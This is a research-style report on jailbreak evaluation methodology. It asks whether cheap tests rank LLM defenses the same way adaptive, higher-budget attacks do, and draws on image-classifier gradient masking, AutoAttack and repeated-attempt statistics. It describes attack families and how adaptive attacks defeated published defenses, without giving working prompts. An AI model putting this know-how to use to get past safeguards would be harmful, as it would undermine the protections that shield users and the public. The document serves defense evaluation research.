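# Do cheap jailbreak evaluations rank defenses the same way as strong attacks?

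## What a jailbreak evaluation measures and what it means to rank defenses

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to make a language model give an answer it would normally refuse to give. Companies train their models to turn down requests for help with weapons, fraud or child sexual exploitation, and many also put filters around the model. But a model that refuses a plain request may comply when the same request is put in a story, in code or in another language.

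Developers and researchers measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks by running attempts and counting how many succeed. They use the counts to compare different models, or the same model with and without a new filter. Most of these tests are cheap, with a few attempts per request and attacks taken from earlier papers. A determined attacker can keep trying, study the defense, and change methods. So it matters whether the defense that does best in a cheap test would also do best against that attacker.

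A defense is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. This includes safety training, so comparing two models means comparing two defenses. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort defenses by when they act. Training comes first, followed by input guards, which screen the prompt and may block it, and input modification, which changes the prompt, for instance by adding a safety instruction. Some defenses intervene in the model's computation while it writes. A second model can then revise the draft answer, and an output guard can read the whole exchange and block the answer. A deployed system may combine several of these defenses.

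### The parts of an evaluation

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide an evaluation into a set of harmful requests, an attack that transforms each request, a target system that responds, and a judge (a person or another model) that decides whether the response counts as harmful. The result is an attack success rate (ASR), which is usually the share of requests, rather than of individual attempts, for which the attack succeeded. A lower ASR means a more robust defense.

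When an attacker gets several tries at each request, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how successes are counted. ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests ten times each and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The average success rate over attempts is 2%, but ASR@10 is 20% if the successes fall on 20 different requests and 2% if they all fall on two.

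*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one example of a jailbreak evaluation. The team sent 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight models with downloadable weights, first unchanged and then transformed by known single-prompt attacks. A panel of language models, calibrated against human ratings, judged the responses. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% across the eleven attacks that the team scored. However, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These models may be robust, may have failed to understand the transformed requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the judging affected the result. Rankings based on plain requests and on attacked requests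 can therefore differ even without a strong attacker.

An ASR is also only an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that people want to compare the underlying probability that an attack succeeds, for a stated kind of attacker and a stated population of requests. They add that flaws in the judge or the counting rule alone can make the comparison invalid.

### How one attack can be stronger than another

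"A stronger attack" can mean one with a larger budget, one that fits the defense better, or one from a different family, meaning that it searches for a working prompt in a different way. People often use the phrase without saying which they mean.

An attack's budget can be measured in several units. The simplest is the number of attempts or of calls to the target model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR, and reports that this number can differ greatly even when single-attempt rates are similar. But Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, observe that helper models, gradient calculations and longer responses all add computation that a count of responses leaves out. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under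 Pressure*, therefore count floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps and can be converted into processor hours or dollars. In their example, one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth, but both score 100% with a budget of ten attempts.

For human attackers, effort is naturally measured in expert time. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a fortyfold increase based on the figures in the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

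A static test uses a fixed set of prompts written without knowledge of the defense under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defense. An experiment in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of adaptation from that of budget. The target was a Llama 3 model behind a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. A search of up to 100 steps reached an ASR of 88.0% when it was run through the model and filter together, but only 8.0% when it ignored the filter. Raising the limit to 500 steps increased the adaptive attack's ASR to 99.3%. In this case, accounting for the filter raised ASR far more than a fivefold increase in budget did. This effect of adaptation is why Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who broke twelve published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object to testing with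 ready-made attacks.

The main families are these:

- Fixed templates wrap the request in ready-made text, such as a role-play frame.
- Repeated sampling sends the same request, or slight variations of it, many times and relies on randomness in the model's responses.
- Rewriting uses a second language model to revise the prompt after each refusal.
- Gradient search uses the model's internal weights to calculate which changes to the prompt make compliance more likely, so it needs access to those weights or to a similar model.
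- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success.
- Human conversation relies on people, who can change tactics as they go.

The last of these is hard to standardize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds among the factors that influence what human testers find.

Attacks cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength, because one that uses more compute may succeed less often. On a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed about 23 trillion operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate with templates, 39 trillion with rewriting and 400 trillion with gradient search. After ten steps, gradient search had succeeded on 73% of requests, compared with 94% for templates and 97% for rewriting.

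### Level and order

A cheap test can get each defense's ASR wrong and still rank the defenses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for someone choosing between two filters, even if the test puts both ASRs far too low, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs an accurate ASR.

For example, Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four successive training stages of one model, Tulu 3: the base model with no safety training, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The supervised version's ASR was 31%, 42% or 50%, depending on the attack family, but the four versions ranked in the same order under all three families. The supervised version was the most robust, followed by the preference-trained version, the reinforcement-learning version and the base model.

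Other models in the same experiments changed places in the ranking. The table below shows four of them, picked for illustration. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

| Model | ASR, rewriting | Rank | ASR, gradient search | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised | 42% | 1 | 31% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 75% | 2 | 67% | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 3 | 36% | 2 |
| Tulu 3, base | 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 |

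Kendall's tau, one of two standard measures of how closely two rankings agree, compares them pair by pair. The four models form six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and the sixth, the two Qwen models, is reversed. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

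If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The two shares add up to 1, so the share in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, which is 5/6 here. A tau of 0.5 means that a quarter of the pairs are in the opposite order.

Spearman's correlation is calculated from the difference between each item's two ranks. With n items and no ties it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences. Two of the four models moved by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Because the differences are squared, one long move lowers the correlation more than several short moves that add up to the same distance. If the last of four defenses moves to first place and the others each drop one place, tau is 0 and Spearman's correlation is −0.2. If the first defense stays first and the other three reverse their order,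 tau is again 0 but Spearman's correlation is +0.2.

Neither measure accounts for the size of the differences in ASR. The Qwen models differ by 23 points in one direction and 31 in the other, but tau would be the same if they differed by one point each way. Short rankings can also agree by chance. Two unrelated rankings of four defenses have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly.

### Ties near 0% and 100%

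All this assumes that the test gives the defenses different scores. Suppose a cheap test gives four defenses ASRs of 0%, 0%, 0% and 12%, and a strong attack gives them 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. Three of the six pairs are tied in the cheap test, and the other three are in the same order in both. The basic form of tau counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement and comes to 0.5. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for ties and comes to 0.71. With either version, (1 + tau)/2 no longer gives the share of pairs in the same order, which is half here. The cheap test puts no pair in the wrong order, but it doesn't distinguish the first three defenses, whose ASRs under the strong attack range from 20% to 80%.

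Real evaluations show such floors. Luo and Han found that three role-play templates, with five queries per request, scored 0% on GPT-4o and at most 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Another template, which disguises the request and had 36 queries, scored 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, a 2026 comparison of 30 attacks on ten models, fifteen attacks scored 0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and one scored 82%. A tester who picked one of the 30 attacks at random would have had an even chance of recording 0% on that model.

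Ceilings are just as common, so using a stronger attack doesn't solve the problem by itself. The disguise template that separated GPT-4o from Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on Vicuna, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, whereas a weaker attack in the same study scored 93%, 30% and 94%. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure elicits harm from both a safe model and an unsafe one 90% of the time, its outcome cannot help to tell them apart. At the floor, the problem is that harmful responses are rare. If a test of 520 prompts produces none, the odds of a 0.1% harm rate relative to a 0.05% rate change only by a factor of 0.77. A good attack for ranking is one whose success depends on the defense, and it may be only moderately strong.

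### Why a measured order can mislead about the worst case

Security researchers usually care about the worst case, R(D), which is the highest ASR that any attack within a stated level of access and budget can reach against defense D. No evaluation tries every such attack, so the highest ASR it finds, L(D), is a lower bound on R(D), aside from sampling noise and judging errors. The difference, R(D) − L(D), is the defense's hidden gap.

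Now suppose that A looks safer than B, so that L(A) is below L(B). Since each worst case is the measured figure plus the hidden gap, R(A) is below R(B) only if A's hidden gap exceeds B's by less than the measured difference. A gap for A that is equal to B's, or smaller, also satisfies this. Take a measured ASR of 5% for A and 20% for B, a difference of 15 points:

| Hidden gap of A | Hidden gap of B | R(A) | R(B) | Worst-case order |
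|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 40 points | 55% | 60% | A still safer |
| 55 points | 40 points | 60% | 60% | Tied |
| 85 points | 40 points | 90% | 60% | B safer |

In the first row, the test understates A's risk elevenfold and B's threefold but still ranks them correctly. Hidden gaps can be very large without changing the order, as long as they are not too unequal. The larger the measured difference between two defenses, the more unequal their gaps can be, so a two-point lead is much easier to reverse than a fifty-point lead.

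Researchers disagree about which attacks an evaluation should allow. Nasr and colleagues want the strongest possible attacker, with no limit on computation, to learn whether a defense works at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply in effect that real attackers have limited resources, so a defense can also protect a system by making attacks require more resources, even if it doesn't make them fail. The second view is more practical for ranking defenses. If experts with enough time get through every system, as AISI's testers have so far, then allowing unlimited resources pushes every R(D) toward 100% and leaves little difference between defenses. Evaluations can still rank them meaningfully by setting a resource limit or comparing the resources needed for a successful attack.

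Hidden gaps are unmeasured, and more attacks can only raise L. Being certain that A is safer requires a mathematical guarantee that R(A) is below L(B). Chen and colleagues derive guarantees for some defenses that randomly alter the prompt before checking it, but these are narrow. For one safety detector based on GPT-4o, they cover changes to about two tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. Without a strong enough guarantee, a ranking depends on reasons to think that the two gaps are similar. Two versions of one filter probably have similar gaps, but defenses that work on different principles may not, as the results of Chen and colleagues show. On the Vicuna model, their attack succeeded on every request against four defenses that always treat the same prompt in the same way, but on only 14% to 38% of requests against three that add randomness. Chen and colleagues do not believe that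 the lower rates reflect the true risk, because the attack could add twenty tokens, enough to change what a harmful request appears to mean. They conclude that randomness made working prompts harder to find but did not eliminate them. The first four defenses have no hidden gap left, since an ASR cannot exceed 100%, but the size of the gap for the other three is unknown.

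## Gradient masking: how defenses for image classifiers rose and fell in the rankings

Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, had a problem much like jailbreaking before chatbots did. Since about 2015, researchers have published defenses for them, and others have retested those defenses with stronger attacks. Many of the defenses now have both a weak and a strong test result on record, so it is possible to count how often the weak test put two defenses in the wrong order and to find out why.

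### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is a picture with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Testers usually limit how far the attacker may change each pixel. A limit of 8/255 means that each color value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so higher is better, unlike with ASR.

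A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this is intractable in general, even for a single-layer network. Testers therefore run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, just as the ASR from a jailbreak test is a lower bound on the worst case.

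The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), requires full access to the network. It uses a loss, a number that goes up as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each pixel value, giving the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value changes. The attacker moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has gone past the limit back inside it, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times:

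x_new = Proj(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x))

Here α is the step size, and Proj stands for bringing values back within the limit.

Adversarial training is the defense that has held up best under re-testing. It runs this attack while the network is learning and trains the network to label the attacked images correctly.

### How a defense can hide its weaknesses

A gradient attack fails if there are no adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, or if they exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Gradient masking is when a defense causes the second kind of failure.

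*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple case in which an undefended network's final scores are rounded very finely. The network's answers hardly change, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. But a rounded score stays flat when a pixel changes by a tiny amount, so the gradient is zero or undefined and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. An attacker can still break the network by trying slightly larger changes and comparing the resulting scores.

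Masking can also arise by accident. A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities p. If y is the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

(p_y − 1) × ∇z_y + the sum of p_i × ∇z_i over all other classes i

where ∇ stands for the gradient of a score. Multiplying every score by the same large number never changes which class comes first. It does push p_y toward 1 and the other probabilities toward 0, so both parts of the expression shrink until the computer rounds them to zero.

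Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a model with masked gradients. It correctly labels 81.30% of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A gradient attack using cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, but a broader set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

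Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied masking that follows from a defense's design. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defense contains a step such as rounding or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomly alter the network or the picture. A gradient calculated for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
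- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that put the picture through many rounds of computation, over which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

Each of the three has a remedy. The attacker can use a smooth approximation of the broken step when calculating the gradient, average the gradient over many random draws, or search over different variables that give a usable gradient.

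Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference whose developers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the six randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its developers had measured a robust accuracy of 32.8% and dismissed an attack over more of the randomness as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over the random changes reduced accuracy to 0%. The other two defenses, adversarial training and a variant of it, did not mask gradients, and the new attacks did not invalidate the claims made for either.

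One of these results also reversed a ranking. Thermometer encoding turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers reported 80% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, which reaches about 50% alone. Athalye and colleagues reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust. They explain that the developers had trained the combined model against a comparatively weak attack, the only one they had for encoded images, and that the model was not robust to a stronger one.

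### Warning signs

A tester who sees only a high robust accuracy cannot tell masking from real robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should arouse suspicion:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the network's internals does better than an attack with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures. An attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed.
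- Random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

A tester can check for all of these signs without knowing the true robust accuracy, and one of them appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Adversarial examples made on a different model, without using the encoded network's gradient, lowered the network's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access lowered it only to 80%. But Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

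They also give a defense no credit for slowing the attacker down. They argue that if two defenses are equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to break is no better than one that takes one second. Ehghaghi and colleagues would give the slower one some credit, but the disagreement may matter less than it seems for gradient masking. Most of the extra work goes into finding out why the gradient fails, and once somebody has published the remedy, later attackers need to do little of that work.

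### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then got past all thirteen recent defenses it tested from leading conferences, using only known tools and simpler attacks than the developers had tried.

Some of the defenses had masked gradients. One, k-winners-take-all, was designed to destroy the gradient by replacing part of the network with a function that jumps whenever the input changes slightly. Its developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the input at each step of their attack. Adversarial training alone would have made the network more robust, as with thermometer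 encoding.

In other cases the developers had just run the attack badly. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree in their errors and combines their answers, and nothing in its design masks gradients. The developers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages, each building on the one before:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
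| Developers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three tries per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of gradient attack on the surviving pictures | 5% |
| Several tries with that attack | 0% |

Nearly half of the total fall in robust accuracy came from changing the step size, which takes no extra computation. Using more than 250 steps made no further difference. The last few pictures were broken only by a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and moves back toward the original. A poorly tuned attack and a masked gradient both give a high robust accuracy that has little to do with how strong the defense is, so the accuracy alone can't be used to tell them apart.

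A third defense, Mixup Inference, blends each picture with others before classifying it. The underlying network had a robust accuracy of 42.5%. Adding the defense raised this to about 57% under the developers' own adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues properly included the blending in their attack, the figure fell to 43.9%. The defended network had ranked well above the undefended one almost entirely because the earlier attack was weak.

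Developers can misread the warning signs of gradient masking. The developers of a defense based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform gray, so no classifier can really be that accurate. They saw that accuracy fell as the limit rose and took this as evidence against masking. At the usual limit, they reported 57% accuracy, which fell below 5% after Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable step.

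Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied. If they are right, ranking many defenses fairly requires an expert to study each one.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as lost if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR uses a new loss:

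DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The numerator is the correct class's lead. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the constant cancels out and can no longer wipe out the gradient. AutoAttack runs this attack nine times per picture, targeting a different wrong class each time. Of the other two attacks, FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random tries and uses only the network's output scores.

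AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models (those without random steps). The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which had taken 180 restarts of PGD to obtain.

The variety of attacks in the set mattered because a single attack could greatly overestimate a model's robust accuracy. Compared with the best of the four attacks, the largest overestimate on any one model was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD-DLR.

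### How far the order changed

The largest comparable group in these results is 25 CIFAR-10 models, all tested with a limit of 8/255. The rank comparisons that follow are this report's own calculations from Croce and Hein's published figures.

The 25 models form 300 pairs. The developers' reported figures and AutoAttack put 204 pairs in the same order and 96 in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is (204 − 96)/300, or 0.36. The models ranked first and second by reported accuracy came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. The table shows these two models and three others, with ranks in brackets.

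| Model | Reported | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under AutoAttack | 62.5% (3) | 61.74% (5) | 59.53% (1) |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% (17) | 44.75% (19) | 44.04% (10) |
| Best by reported accuracy | 68.7% (1) | 71.40% (2) | 36.45% (17) |
| Second by reported accuracy | 66.9% (2) | 69.62% (3) | 26.93% (22) |
| Last under AutoAttack | 31.4% (24) | 89.48% (1) | 0.00% (25) |

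The reported figures came from different tests, since each group of developers chose its own attack and some used only part of the test pictures. Croce and Hein ran APGD-CE on every model with the same settings, yet it produced a worse ranking than the reported figures. It reversed 116 of the 300 pairs, for a tau of 0.23, and its top-ranked model got every picture wrong under the full set of attacks. Running the same attack on every defense doesn't give a reliable ranking if some of the defenses happen to disable that attack.

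Most of the reversals involve the nine models whose robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Among the other 16 models, the reported figures reverse only nine of 120 pairs, and tau rises to 0.85. APGD-CE reverses seven, and its tau is 0.88. The hidden gaps described earlier would produce this pattern. The developers of the 16 models had overestimated robust accuracy by less than 6 points, so the errors were nearly equal and largely cancelled out when the models were compared. For the other nine models, the errors ranged from about 12 to 40 points. The reported figures reverse 87 of the 180 pairs that include at least one of those nine, close to the half expected by chance.

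So a low-compute test ranked the ordinary models well, but identifying the nine models to leave out requires AutoAttack. An evaluator who has only the low-compute test cannot identify them, because their reported figures range from 15.5% to 68.7% and overlap with those of the ordinary models.

One of the warning signs would have helped: Square Attack, which uses no gradient, lowered accuracy more than APGD-CE did on five of the nine models and on none of the other 16. If an evaluator had run just these two attacks and set aside those five models, APGD-CE's tau on the remaining 20 would have been 0.65 instead of 0.23. Two models not flagged this way account for 26 of the 33 pairs still in the wrong order. The result is encouraging, but it comes from applying the check in hindsight to one set of models.

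APGD-DLR alone came even closer to AutoAttack's ranking, reversing just three of the 300 pairs, for a tau of 0.98. Some of this agreement is automatic, because APGD-DLR is part of AutoAttack and usually its most successful part. It also ran nine times per picture while APGD-CE ran once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new loss and how much from the extra runs.

### A standing ranking

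Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its first published description covered more than 120 evaluations, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random steps, and classifiers that run an optimization loop on each image. These closely match the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They admit that excluding these defenses may bias the leaderboard. The ranking is therefore trustworthy partly because it omits the defenses most likely to disrupt it.

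RobustBench lists the AutoAttack figure next to the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. For the top three models in the original paper, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 points and gave the same ranking. All three models used forms of adversarial training. AutoAttack also warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. This automates a check for one of the old warning signs of gradient masking.

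At the time, only one model on the leaderboard had triggered this warning, a network with k-winners-take-all. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it further to 7.40%, still well above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached on another network with the same defense.

Other defenses have since beaten AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes random combinations of gradient-masking models that scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, far above any model in the table above. Adaptive attacks reduced that score to virtually zero. RobustBench would have refused these models because they are random, but anyone who runs AutoAttack independently gets only a warning that is easy to overlook.

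*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that this defense masked gradients and was much less robust than its developers had claimed. The defense had seemed credible because its AutoAttack score was high but believable, and because the image changes that fooled it looked meaningful to people, which researchers had taken as a sign of real robustness.

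Plain PGD also still overstates robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one model kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The ranking can also depend on how much the attack may change the image. One of the study's four training methods ranked second at a limit of 2/255 and last, with 0% accuracy, at 8/255.

AutoAttack is also too strong for some comparisons, as very effective jailbreaks are, because it breaks nearly every model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers, most of them without adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduces nearly all of those to below 10% accuracy. A milder test showed improvements in two settings where AutoAttack showed no change, though the differences were not statistically significant.

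### Do language-model defenses mask in the same way?

Gradient search against a language model can fail regardless of the defense because words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels can. The attacker has to convert the change the gradient indicates into actual tokens, and Nasr and colleagues call the search brittle because of this conversion. A low ASR under gradient search is therefore weak evidence of either robustness or masking.

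A tester with access to the model's weights can avoid the problem by changing the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. These numbers can vary smoothly, as pixels do. An attack that is allowed to change them without limit should nearly always succeed, much like an attack on an image classifier that is allowed to replace the whole picture.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used this as a check in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Circuit breakers are a form of safety training that disrupts the model's internal state when it handles a harmful request. Their developers had reported that an unlimited attack of this kind reached an ASR of 15.7% on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model. Schwinn and Geisler thought these figures looked too good. They changed the attack's optimizer and starting point, without using more compute, and the ASRs rose to 57.2% and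 51.7%. When they then collected 20 responses per request instead of one, both ASRs reached 100%.

This shows that the first evaluation was far too favorable, but not how circuit breakers rank against other defenses. Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model also reached 100% under the new attack, so its success rates don't distinguish models with circuit breakers from models with other safety training or none. The last increase also reflects a switch from one response per request to ASR@20. Schwinn and Geisler regard the attack as a sanity check and as unrealistic for models whose weights are secret. Their results also don't show that circuit breakers mask gradients. The original attack was very sensitive to one of its settings, so it may just have been badly tuned, like the ten-step attack on Ensemble Diversity.

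A newer defense comes closer to deliberate masking. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its refusal behavior by finding the internal signal that carries it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) protects models by adding a strong decoy signal, so that the attacker finds and removes the decoy and the refusals remain. Like masking, this defense leaves the weakness in place and makes it hard to find, although the misleading signal is not a gradient and the attacker changes the model instead of the input.

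Muhamed and colleagues tested a protected Llama 3 model against six sizes of one attack. Without the defense, the ASR was 80%.

| Attack size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 4% | 16% | 21% | 29% | 39% | 79% |

The defense seems to solve the problem against the smallest attack but makes almost no difference against the largest. A tester who enlarged the wrong part of the attack could easily have missed this, because the attack success rate stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of example prompts the attacker learned from rose from 32 to 1,024 of each type.

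Their mathematical analysis helps explain the decline. If the decoys have a fixed total strength B and the defender needs k independent decoys, the weakest can be no stronger than B/√k. A single decoy can have the full strength B and gives the best protection against the smallest attack, but larger attacks require the defender to divide that strength among several decoys. In a separate comparison, going from one group of decoys to four raised the ASR of the smallest attack from 10% to 27% but lowered that of a size-16 attack from 5% to 2%. Which version ranks higher therefore depends on the attack, although the three-point difference at size 16 could be chance.

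The same paper compares this defense with three kinds of safety training as an attacker repeats the attack for up to eight rounds, using the results of earlier rounds. The attacker can stop at any point, so the highest ASR is the one that counts:

| Defense | ASR, first round | Highest ASR in eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RepBend | 4% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% |
| Decoys, eight groups | 0% | 65% |
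| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% |

Five of the six pairs of defenses reverse their order after the first round, and the sixth is tied in that round, which gives a tau of −0.83. Most of the gaps are only a few points, so the reversal shouldn't be given much weight. Circuit breakers fall more substantially, from a tie for best in the first round to 17 points behind RepBend. ReFAT's low figure in the first round is also less impressive than it looks, because the attack cut the model's conversation quality score from 7.37 to 2.46, and a model that can barely hold a conversation won't give much harmful help either.

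## Attack budget: why the order of two defenses can reverse as attempts increase

In the decoy experiment, most pairs of defenses reversed order when the attacker had eight rounds instead of one. Repeated jailbreak attempts can also reverse the order of two defenses. Extra attempts can't lower a defense's ASR, but they raise some defenses' ASRs much faster than others, depending on how each defense's failures are spread over the requests.

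### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attacker sends the same request repeatedly, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each request has its own p, and the ASR averages over requests:

ASR@N = average over requests of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

For N = 1 the bracket equals p, so ASR@1 is the mean of p and does not depend on how p is spread across requests. When N is large, (1 − p)^N is practically zero except for requests whose p is small compared with 1/N, so ASR@N depends on how many requests have a p near zero. A request with p = 0.5 contributes ten times as much to ASR@1 as one with p = 0.05, but after 200 attempts the attack has almost certainly succeeded on both.

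Suppose that under defense A, 10% of requests succeed on half of attempts and the rest never succeed, while under defense B, every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt.

| Attempts | ASR of A | ASR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 63.4% |

At one attempt, A's ASR is five times B's. B's ASR passes A's at the eleventh attempt and is more than six times as high at 100 attempts.

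ASR@1 only loosely constrains ASR@100. For a given ASR@1, ASR grows fastest with more attempts if every request has the same per-attempt success probability p, and it doesn't grow at all if each request either always succeeds or never does. An ASR@1 of 1% is therefore compatible with an ASR@100 anywhere from 1% to 63%, and an ASR@1 of 5% with anywhere from 5% to 99%. These ranges overlap, so without some knowledge of how p varies across requests, even a fivefold difference in ASR@1 doesn't determine which defense has the higher ASR@100.

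### Which defense is safer, and for whom

B is safer against a large number of people who each ask once. A million single requests, spread evenly over the test set, would get about 50,000 harmful answers from A and 10,000 from B. B is also safer against someone who would accept any harmful answer and tries a different request each time.

A is safer against an attacker who wants one particular answer and will keep trying. Nine requests in ten never succeed against A, while every request eventually succeeds against B, after 100 attempts on average. But A offers poor protection if the requests that do succeed include those about weapons. A is probably also easier to repair, since testers would find the requests it fails to block within a few attempts.

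The developer can also change which defense is better by limiting attempts. If the service reliably stopped people after ten attempts at a request, B would have the lower ASR at every budget an attacker could use.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

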